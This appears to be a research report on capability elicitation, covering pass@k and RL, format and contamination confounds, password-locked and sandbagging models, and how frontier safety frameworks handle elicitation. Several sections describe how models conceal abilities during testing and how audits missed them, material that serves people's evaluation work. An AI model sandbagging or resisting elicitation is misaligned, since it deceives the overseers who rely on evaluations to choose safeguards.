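Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. Answers to AIME, a competition often used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A set of 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time, and a model whose answers vary more benefits more from guessing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and others in which RL did improve reasoning when the evaluation considered the reasoning as well as the answer. It also cites *ProRL* (Liu and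 others, 2025), which found that longer, carefully controlled RL could extend what a model was able to solve.

Cai and colleagues themselves trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A problem that the model never solves teaches it nothing under plain RL. In GRPO, the method they used, this is because the training signal compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

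where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every $r_i$ equals $\bar r$, so every $\hat A_i$ is zero.

Their curriculum tries to get around this. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of the model's ability. They picked ten problems that the model solved only rarely and ten that it failed to solve at all, trained it on a teacher's solutions to those twenty, and then ran RL on a range of problems chosen to suit the model. The changes in pass@256 below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points:

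| Model | Plain RL | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

Plain RL produced a large gain for Qwen3-8B and an equally large loss for Llama, so the average makes it look as if RL adds nothing. On two of the three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B even improved more with plain RL than with the curriculum. Whether RL extends what a model can solve seems to depend heavily on the model.

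The curriculum's gain came from both RL and the teacher's solutions, which supplied material from outside the model. Some of the gain may also be noise. Of 538 cases in which a base model failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the curriculum model solved 226, but it also failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded. A model that solves a problem once in 370 attempts on average has an even chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base models would probably have solved some of the 226 in a second round of sampling.

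The starting scores may also understate what the models could do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8% of MATH500 on the first attempt here, compared with the 64.6% that Morris and colleagues reported. The DeepSeek model, which is built for long reasoning, solved only 15.2%. If the test cut off long replies or rejected correct answers over their format, the models may already have been able to solve some of the problems counted as newly solved.

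Pass@k also requires choosing a number of attempts, k, and that choice can determine whether an ability counts as already present. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts every ability would count as present. It takes about 8 bits to single out a solution that turns up once in 256 attempts and about 30 bits for one that turns up once in a billion. The second solution takes far more attempts to find, but nothing else changes abruptly between the two cases.

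The curriculum experiment shows how much the two tests can disagree. Judged by pass@256, it gave the models abilities they had lacked. But the outside teaching was only about 60 worked solutions per model, very little material for teaching mathematics from scratch. A model that gains so much from so few examples must already have had most of what it needed, even if 256 attempts were not enough to show it.

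## False readings and the controls that catch them

A low parameter count is evidence of a latent ability only if the trained parameters bring out the ability the test is meant to measure. They might instead correct the format of the answers, help the model recall problems it has already seen, or do the task themselves. A high count can also mislead, because a sweep can miss a small change that works.

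### Answer format and the untrained score

Morris and colleagues give two GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, 76% in one experiment and 88.2% in their main table. Training 13 parameters seems to add 15 points in the first case and 3.6 in the second. The two runs used different training problems but ended at almost the same score, so nearly all of the difference in gains comes from the baseline. If the model could already score 88.2%, changing the test set-up alone would have added 12 of the 15 points.

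The 3-billion-parameter model shows a similar discrepancy, so a mix-up between the two models probably isn't the explanation. The main table also gives 76.0% as this smaller model's untrained score. But in an experiment on number formats, a tiny update brought it to 70%, which Morris and colleagues describe as a gain of over 10 points, so its untrained score there must have been below 60%. Their own set-up seems to give untrained models lower scores than the set-up from which they borrowed the table's baselines.

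Such differences can have trivial causes. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who study how to elicit abilities without correct labels, found that the prompts in an earlier experiment ended with a stray space. Llama models normally attach a space to the front of the next word, so a separate space in their training text usually comes before a number. After "The capital of France is" and a stray space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly for prompts without examples and more for prompts with them.

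*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect on MATH-500. Two pre-trained Qwen models did much worse when the problems came in the official chat template, which pre-training had not prepared them for. RL then appeared to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B a great deal, but much of the gain only restored the score it had already reached without the template.

The program that reads the answers can also create a false gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared 7-billion-parameter models before and after RL on mathematics, using three general multiple-choice tests. Across four before-and-after pairs, answer-reading programs copied from public code reported an average gain of 22.5 points. Lyu re-read the same outputs with a program that accepts an answer in a box or in the text, and found a gain of 4.0 points. The remaining 18.5 points, 82% of the reported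 gain, came from RL teaching the models to put their answers in a box, where most of the public programs look first. When independent language models read the outputs instead, that share was 77%.

This result does not carry over directly to GSM8K. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the models boxed 96–97% of their readable answers both before and after RL, so programs that read only the box reported almost no false gain. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe also showed almost no false gain on multiple choice. The size of the effect has to be measured case by case, but this only requires re-reading saved outputs, not new training.

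Another control is to train the model on format alone. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that rewarding the right format, whatever the answer, improved the model as much as rewarding correctness during the first 15 training steps, and it attributes about 85% of the improvement in that phase to format. Format-only training then levelled off, while training on correctness kept improving the model. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which rewards a model for being confident in its answers, used the same control. Format-only training scored higher than the untrained model in all 20 comparisons across models and benchmarks, by 0.2 to 7.6 points.

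An experimenter can build this into the recovered gap by replacing the untrained score with $s_f$, the score after format-only training:

$$G_f(k) = \frac{s_k - s_f}{s_{\text{full}} - s_f}$$

Suppose a model scores 50% untrained, 62% after format-only training, 70% with a small change and 72% with full fine-tuning. Measured from the untrained score, the small change recovers 20 of the 22 points gained by full fine-tuning, or 91%. If the format-only score is the baseline instead, it recovers 8 of 10 points, or 80%. The ratio is still high, but the small change now accounts for a gain of only 8 points rather than 20.

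Examples in the prompt can have much the same effect as format training. Shrivastava's group found that a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. In their GSM8K task, models judged whether a proposed solution was right. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 51% with no examples, which is near chance, about 61% with four randomly labelled examples and about 68% with sixteen correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about which solutions are right, so the first 10 of those 17 points can only have come from making the task and the form of the answer clearer.

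A model that fails only because its answers are laid out wrongly does have the ability, and fixing the format is still a kind of elicitation. But the count then measures only the number of parameters needed to correct the format, and it might have been zero with a better prompt.

### Tests the model has already seen

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems were in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first part of a problem and checking whether they could write the rest. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 problem word for word and then answered it correctly.

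When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, neither model completed any problem. Qwen completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition and none from 2025.

This matters for the 13-parameter result because the main table uses some of the same benchmarks. The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B, the pre-trained model behind the Instruct version, completed problems exactly, alongside the gap that the Instruct model recovered in Morris and colleagues' experiments.

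| Benchmark | Problems completed from the first 60% (%) | Gap recovered with 13 parameters (%) | Gap recovered with 196 parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 21.2 | 74 | 88 |
| AMC | 33.7 | 75 | 85 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 76 | 80 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 11 | 88 |

Training 13 parameters recovered about three-quarters of the gap on each of the three benchmarks the model had partly memorized, but only a ninth on Minerva, which it had not. Training 49 parameters still recovered only 7% on Minerva. In the 3-billion-parameter model, recovery on Minerva also jumped, from 11% with 16 parameters to 74% with 252.

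The evidence is too thin to conclude that the smallest updates mainly helped the model recall problems it had seen. Minerva has only 272 problems, so its scores have a standard error of nearly 3 points, and its questions come from university science courses, which may call for a different kind of adjustment. The two groups may also have used different AMC problems. Still, the number of parameters needed depends heavily on the benchmark, and an average over all of them hides this.

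Rewarding a model at random is another way to look for contamination, since random rewards can't teach it which answers are right. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Wu's group then generated new arithmetic problems of any chosen length, which no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards didn't reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it.

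Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped on MATH-500 by drawing out memorized answers. That is plausible, but evaluating long arithmetic expressions is also a very different task from solving competition problems. Format may also explain part of the gain. Lyu cites an experiment in which rewarding a model only for using an answer box gave about half the MATH-500 gain of a true reward. The completion test is more direct evidence of contamination.

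Testing a model on altered benchmark problems can show whether its ability extends beyond the benchmark. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 on GSM8K with worked answers in several styles. With one style, the model scored 64.8% on the ordinary test but averaged 35.1% on five altered versions designed to be harder or to contain distractions.

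Training can also damage related abilities. David and colleagues found that an adapter trained on sound mathematics data kept only 44% of the frozen model's accuracy on harder mathematics, while one trained on mismatched reasoning and then heavily compressed kept 97%. The two did about equally well on the original task, so testing on that task alone would not have distinguished them.

### When the adapter supplies the ability

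Like a long soft prompt, an adapter may supply the ability itself rather than unlock one the model already has. The clearest way to check is to attach the adapter to an untrained network.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) froze the random weights inside small transformers and trained only the input embeddings and the output layer. With a width of 1,024, these networks got 100% on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, finding a value given earlier in the text, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. With a width of 16, they got 1.3% on modular addition.

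Training only 8,192 parameters was enough for a perfect score at checking parentheses. These were the token embeddings and the output layer, which together have 2 × 4 × 1,024 numbers because the task has a vocabulary of four tokens. A researcher who saw only the count and the score might conclude that the network had learned about parentheses before the experiment began.

Zhong and Andreas explain the result as subspace selection. A wide random network computes many things at once, and the trained embeddings steer its activations into a small region where it performs the right computation. To test this, they had random networks imitate other small networks, and the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network went from 12 to 32. The method seems to work only when a task needs few dimensions.

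Freezing the random weights worked much less well for storing facts. Networks with frozen random weights learned 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations between numbers, compared with 80.5% for fully trained networks. On simple children's stories, a random network with about 10 million trained parameters did only as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The random network's text was mostly grammatical but made little sense.

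In *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on frozen random networks, along with parts such as embeddings and output layers. They trained between 0.5% and 40% of the parameters and report recovering 96–100% of fully trained performance on nine benchmarks.

That summary overstates the results. The networks for two of the benchmarks, film reviews and photographs of flowers, had pre-trained weights. Replacing these with random weights lowered the flower classifier's score by about 40 points. On WikiText-103, a language-modelling benchmark, the largest random network reached a loss of 3.95 nats, compared with 3.16 for full training. This means it gave the correct next token less than half the probability that the fully trained network did, on a geometric average. The percentages also include what guessing would achieve. On a test of molecular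 properties, an AUROC of 0.756 is 97.5% of the fully trained 0.776, but only 93% of the improvement over chance.

Some of the results are still good examples of an adapter performing a task without help from the frozen weights. On handwritten digits, a rank-8 adapter reached about 96% with random frozen weights, and did equally well with those weights set to zero. For predicting deaths in intensive care, a rank-1 adapter with 3,482 trained parameters almost matched full training. When the researchers shrank the whole network to 2,210 parameters, rank 1 fell well short of full training and only rank 4 caught up. The smallest sufficient rank therefore depended on the network's size as well as the task.

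Unlike these tasks, GSM8K requires the model to understand ordinary English, know facts such as the number of items in a dozen, and carry out several steps in the right order. The random networks were bad at storing facts and modelling language, and the untrained Olmo3-7B stayed near zero on GSM8K whatever program Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave it. Thirteen parameters also take up at most 208 bits, far too little to hold English and arithmetic. An adapter with millions of parameters could plausibly do the whole of a simple, self-contained task, but 13 parameters could not do the whole of GSM8K.

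### Sweeps that miss a small change

Counts can be too high for more ordinary reasons. Training may find the right direction but move too far along it. David and colleagues describe this with a simple approximation. If $U(\alpha)$ is the model's performance with the trained update applied at strength $\alpha$, then

$$U(\alpha) \approx U(0) + \alpha g - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 h$$

Here $g$ is the rate at which performance first improves along the update, and $h$ is how quickly that rate falls. Performance peaks at strength $\alpha^* = g/h$, and any strength between zero and $2\alpha^*$ beats the untrained model. If $\alpha^*$ is 0.3, the full update ($\alpha = 1$) is past the 0.6 limit and makes the model worse than no training, but 30% of it would help. An experimenter should therefore test a failed adapter at half, a quarter and a tenth of its strength before recording a failure, and choose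 the strength using problems outside the test set.

The training data can also raise the count. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* compared different styles of worked answer to the same GSM8K problems, using 30 sizes of LoRA for the larger Gemma model. By the study's measure, that model required 1.49 million parameters with answers that imitated a computer program and 2.05 million with answers that included a lot of reviewing. This increase of more than a third came from how the answers were written.

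The family of changes may also be unsuitable. LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA save parameters by freezing the directions in which an update can act, and an adapter with enough parameters can still fail if those directions are poorly chosen. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) tested this by freezing one of LoRA's two thin matrices. When the frozen directions had no overlap with those that ordinary LoRA learned, the adapter recovered about 18% of the gap to ordinary LoRA, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With a modest overlap (a squared cosine of one quarter), it recovered 91% on a set of science questions and 87% on a formatting task.

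The study also froze both thin matrices and trained only a small core between them, as LoRA-XS does. With directions taken from a trained LoRA, the core scored 81.0% on the formatting task, against 81.4% for ordinary LoRA. The core's size is not a valid count of the parameters needed, because the directions already contain information from training on the task. But the result shows that a small adapter can have enough parameters and still fail because they act in the wrong directions.

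### Abilities hidden behind a password

All these errors are easier to detect when researchers know the correct answer. They can hide an ability in a model themselves, then check whether an elicitation method finds it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, an influential 2024 study, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models on two kinds of example:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

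Here $y_{\text{weak}}$ is a much weaker model's answer to the problem $x$, $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a strong answer, and pwd is the password. The model's score with the password measures how much ability a method should recover without it.

The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. For the first three, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. An evaluator who tried only ten such examples could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

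Poor demonstrations limited what fine-tuning could recover. A locked model trained on a weaker model's demonstrations surpassed the weaker model but often fell far short of its own hidden ability, however many demonstrations the training included. This is a serious problem for evaluating a model that may be more capable than the people writing the demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the coding ability. It worked poorly for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so hardly ever produced a correct solution to learn from.

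Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject outside the locked set was much less effective. Oddly, on two of the four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on the weak model's answers slightly raised its score. A score can therefore rise slightly after training even when the training answers are no better than the model's current ones.

A password lock may be easier to remove than a natural limitation. The researchers had trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. They tested part of this concern with small models that learned a toy task and its lock from scratch. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had acquired the lock through fine-tuning.

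In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues strengthened the lock on password-locked models by adding circuit breaking, which also trains the model's internal activations to differ when the password is missing. They then compared prompting, steering vectors and fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, while steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken model. Combining methods helped. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access to do it.

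A sweep that changes only the input could miss the coding ability, so researchers need to confirm a failure with one kind of change by trying another.

### A blind test

Unlike the researchers who build a locked model, an evaluator in practice does not know what to look for. Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic therefore ran a blind test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation.

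One team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two were sandbaggers with password-locked abilities, and three were honest but had harmless quirks that might look suspicious, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, without training them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. Linear probes gave useful signals, but the quirks also triggered them.

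The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 demonstrations by a stronger model. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model. But the team classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved the honest models too.

A gain from very little training is good evidence that an ability was latent, but poor evidence that anyone had hidden it. Neither demonstrations from other tasks nor training the models not to refuse worked. The test can't provide reliable error rates because it used so few models, all built from one base model. Fine-tuning may also be less effective against concealment that doesn't depend on a simple password. A model might resist the training, so even a careful sweep could overestimate the number of parameters needed.

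### Short keys that are hard to find

A password also shows why a short key may be hard to find. Suppose the password is eight tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. Writing it down takes 8 × 15 = 120 bits, less than the 208 bits for 13 parameters. But there are about $10^{36}$ possible passwords, and if only an exact match works, a wrong guess gives no hint about what to try next. At a million guesses a second, finding the password would take more than $10^{22}$ years on average.

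The number of bits in a key grows in proportion to its length, but each added bit doubles the number of blind guesses needed to find it. Searching for 13 parameters would be as hopeless as guessing a key if the model's performance gave no guidance. Training finds them because the optimizer can use partial success to determine which way to adjust them.

Training can also unlock a model without revealing the eight-token password. A single demonstration often suffices, because many different changes to the weights have the same effect. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola) finds that weights that solve specific tasks are common near those of a large pre-trained model, but rare near those of small or untrained models. The difficulty of elicitation therefore depends on the length of the shortest key, the number of keys that work, and whether anything guides the search.

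An evaluator who doesn't know the password needs another way to unlock the capability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) starts with a prefill, where the evaluator writes the start of the model's reply. This recovers part of a locked ability without demonstrations or training. The study then compares the model's activity with and without the prefill to identify attention heads that may be involved in the lock.

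### Controls to run with a sweep

Fresh test problems and a second program for reading answers require no extra training, so an experimenter can start with those. The random base model control matters most for large adapters and simple tasks. A transfer test should use a different answer format, since a model that has only learned to put answers in a box will improve on any test that requires a box.

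Donoway and colleagues found that shuffling the labels reduced the generalizable information in the data to nearly zero. A model's score can still rise after training on shuffled labels if the training clarifies the format or draws out memorized answers. That rise estimates how much of the original gain did not depend on correct labels.

| Control | What to do | Sign of a misleading count |
|---|---|---|
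| Random base model | Train the same adapter on an untrained network of the same design | The untrained network also reaches the target |
| Shuffled labels | Train on answers to the wrong problems, or give rewards at random | The score still rises substantially |
| Format-only training | Reward the layout and ignore the answer | Most of the original gain remains |
| Fresh test items | Use problems written after the model's release or generated at random | The gain is much smaller than on the old test |
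| Transfer to an unseen task | Test a related skill with a different answer format, without further training | The score stays flat or falls |
| Second family of changes | Repeat the sweep with another kind of adapter and compare the sizes in bits | One family succeeds at a small size and the other fails or needs far more bits |
| Planted ability | Lock a known ability in a copy of the model and run the sweep without the password | The sweep misses the ability or finds it only with a large change |

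## What safety frameworks now require of capability elicitation

Large AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If the testers miss a latent ability, the company may release the model with too little protection. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they test and how they will act on the results.

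### From a test result to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires added safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) sets one by working out how a model could cause severe harm in some field, then identifying the least ability the model would need to play a part in that harm. The company periodically tests its models with evaluations meant to give warning before a model reaches the threshold, and has a plan of safeguards to apply.

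The thresholds are written as descriptions of capabilities rather than as test scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Nobody can test that directly, so the company runs substitute tests and makes a judgment.

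OpenAI's safety framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. The company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) classifies all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI added safeguards to match. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra.

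Test results depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts, and the developer has set a warning threshold of 50%. With one attempt per task, the model scores 10%. If testers allow more attempts and count any success, it scores 41% with five attempts and 72% with twelve, which crosses the threshold. Developers use different numbers of attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists five for long virology tasks at Anthropic and twelve for hacking exercises at OpenAI.

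Other elicitation choices can matter more. A model that refuses every request scores zero even on tasks it can do, and a password-locked model can look weak until someone trains it on one good demonstration.

### What the four frameworks ask for

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has no specific rule on elicitation. The company promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, and a report every three to six months covering the evidence on its models' capabilities. It says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

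Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter. The policy's changelog records that the original testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation, which would be $1 million for a training run that cost $100 million. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. The current text, which follows a complete rewrite in February 2026, includes neither requirement.

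The thresholds do describe the people a model might help. For novel biological weapons, the policy's example is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. This tells testers what kind of user to consider, but the policy doesn't require them to work as hard as such a team would. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal obligations, describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary.

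Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, commits the company to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolding available, to approximate the high end of what someone misusing the model could get from it. Testers match their methods to the access such a person would have, so they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a clause in which OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations.

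Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The 2025 version's wording on elicitation is fairly loose. The company seeks to give a model suitable scaffolding and "other augmentations" so that the tests also cover systems people are likely to build with it. Those augmentations could include fine-tuning, but the wording doesn't mention it. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk considers the new version an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

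Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers did not write for themselves, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its risks are acceptable. They must also use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, to reduce the chance of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. The Code's examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and changing the amount of computing at test time.

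The Code gives fine-tuning only as an example, so a signatory could argue that a particular test doesn't need it. But the Code also requires testers to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If those people could plausibly fine-tune the model, testing with prompts alone would be hard to defend.

| Framework | Is fine-tuning required? | Is a version without refusals tested? | Whose resources must testers match? | Safety margin |
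|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No rule | No rule, though Anthropic does it in practice | No rule | No number |
| OpenAI, version 2 | If the weights will be released | Yes | The high end of expected misuse | No number; each result is a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 wording | Not named | Not named | People likely to build systems with the model | Early warning before the threshold; no number |
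| EU Code of Practice | Named as an example | Evaluators should have the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | People who might misuse the model | Must be "appropriate"; no number |

None of the four uses a parameter count or a bit count.

### Margins in compute and in time

A developer needs a safety margin because testers may miss a capability and because a model can improve after the test as users find better prompts and tools. Anthropic's first policy measured this margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The policy called for a 6× buffer, so that a model trained with six times the effective compute would still be below the threshold.

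How long such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. The current policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a 6× buffer lasts log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the buffer would last about five months.

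Elicitation can use up a buffer much faster. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much extra training compute would give the same benefit as improvements made after training, such as tools, prompting methods and fine-tuning. Most were worth more than a 5× increase and some more than 20×, so a single good method could use up a 6× buffer. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training.

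Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer in October 2024 because, according to its changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed. The company also lengthened the interval between full assessments, which were now due after six months of accumulated post-training improvements instead of three, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and left the company to decide how far that was.

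The EU Code's margin has no unit either, but signatories setting it must take into account specific uncertainties, including under-elicitation and improvements after the assessment. A company would then have to explain why its margin covers a change its testers did not try.

A threshold can also be reached without any test result. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling of the rate of AI progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. On November 10, 2026, it declared this threshold met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company concluded that the model itself had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because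 the system card's conclusion covers only that model, while the declaration rests on a forecast. Better elicitation of current models would not have settled whether this threshold was met.

### Advice from outside evaluators

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists full elicitation as a common element in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By full elicitation, it means testing a model in a way that doesn't underestimate it. Under METR's 2024 guidelines on capability elicitation, testers first make a reasonable effort with standard methods, then read through the remaining failures and sort them into real and spurious. A failure is real if the model seems to lack the ability. Spurious failures, such as refusals or badly formatted commands, could probably be fixed with a little more work, so they are poor evidence that a model is safe.

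This sorting is a judgment about whether an ability is latent or absent, and a minimal parameter count is meant to help with the same judgment. Its advantage is that it works for long tasks that no small training run covers. But it depends on the tester recognizing fixable mistakes, and a model that conceals an ability may not make obvious ones.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A Structured Protocol for Elicitation Experiments* (2025) addresses a different problem, how to test by experiment whether an elicitation technique works at all. The institute's blind test of sandbagging is more relevant to what kind of access testers need, because training the models restored the hidden performance. Neither organization sets binding thresholds for developers, so the table omits them.

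### What Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows what a developer does when its policy leaves the methods open. The two are the same model with different safeguards. (Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November.)

For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including an earlier "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusals had lowered scores in expert red teaming (attempts to get dangerous help from the model), in trials measuring how much the model helps people, and in automated tests for the lower weapons threshold. Several reported scores therefore come from the helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed,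 though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions.

The card is inconsistent about which snapshot Anthropic tested. Its summary says Anthropic ran all the risk evaluations on the final snapshot, but the detailed section describes the earlier one. An earlier snapshot may be weaker than the model users get, though Anthropic describes this one as representative.

The red teamers generally had extended thinking, web search and research tools. The card's account of the tests for the lower threshold mentions no fine-tuning on biology tasks. The Future of Life Institute's list of methods that Anthropic reported in 2025 also omits fine-tuning for a particular test, though it includes extra computing, scaffolding, repeated prompting, tools and helpful-only versions. Training a model not to refuse removes one obstacle, but it may not bring out other latent abilities.

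The model's usefulness still depended heavily on who was using it. Experts rated its help from 0, meaning nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, meaning rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Some of this difference may come from how strictly they graded, but some presumably comes from how much useful information each was able to get from the model. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information.

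On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Slightly weaker elicitation could have brought the first score below 0.80. The safeguards would have been the same either way, because Anthropic already treated earlier models as having reached the lower capability threshold as a precaution. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the higher threshold.

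Small changes to a test can also reorder models. Anthropic updated a multimodal virology test to let newer models use their thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version and lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic reasonably doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, but they show why a few points near a threshold shouldn't be given much weight.

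The case for testing without refusals is clearest in tests of influence campaigns. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the fully trained model kept refusing, so ability could be measured only in the helpful-only version. That version was well below what an autonomous campaign would need. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for a harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people.

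### Fine-tuning for the worst case before an open release

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can train away the refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to do what a capable attacker would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

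They trained the model to stop refusing, then used RL to make it as capable as possible in two fields. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. They then compared its results with those of other open models and OpenAI's closed model o3.

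The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The argument is that gpt-oss is less capable than o3, and o3 is below the High threshold. The second claim depends on the tests of o3, so any ability those tests missed would weaken the conclusion about gpt-oss too. The comparison with other open models doesn't depend on o3, but it only shows how much the release adds to what an attacker could already download.

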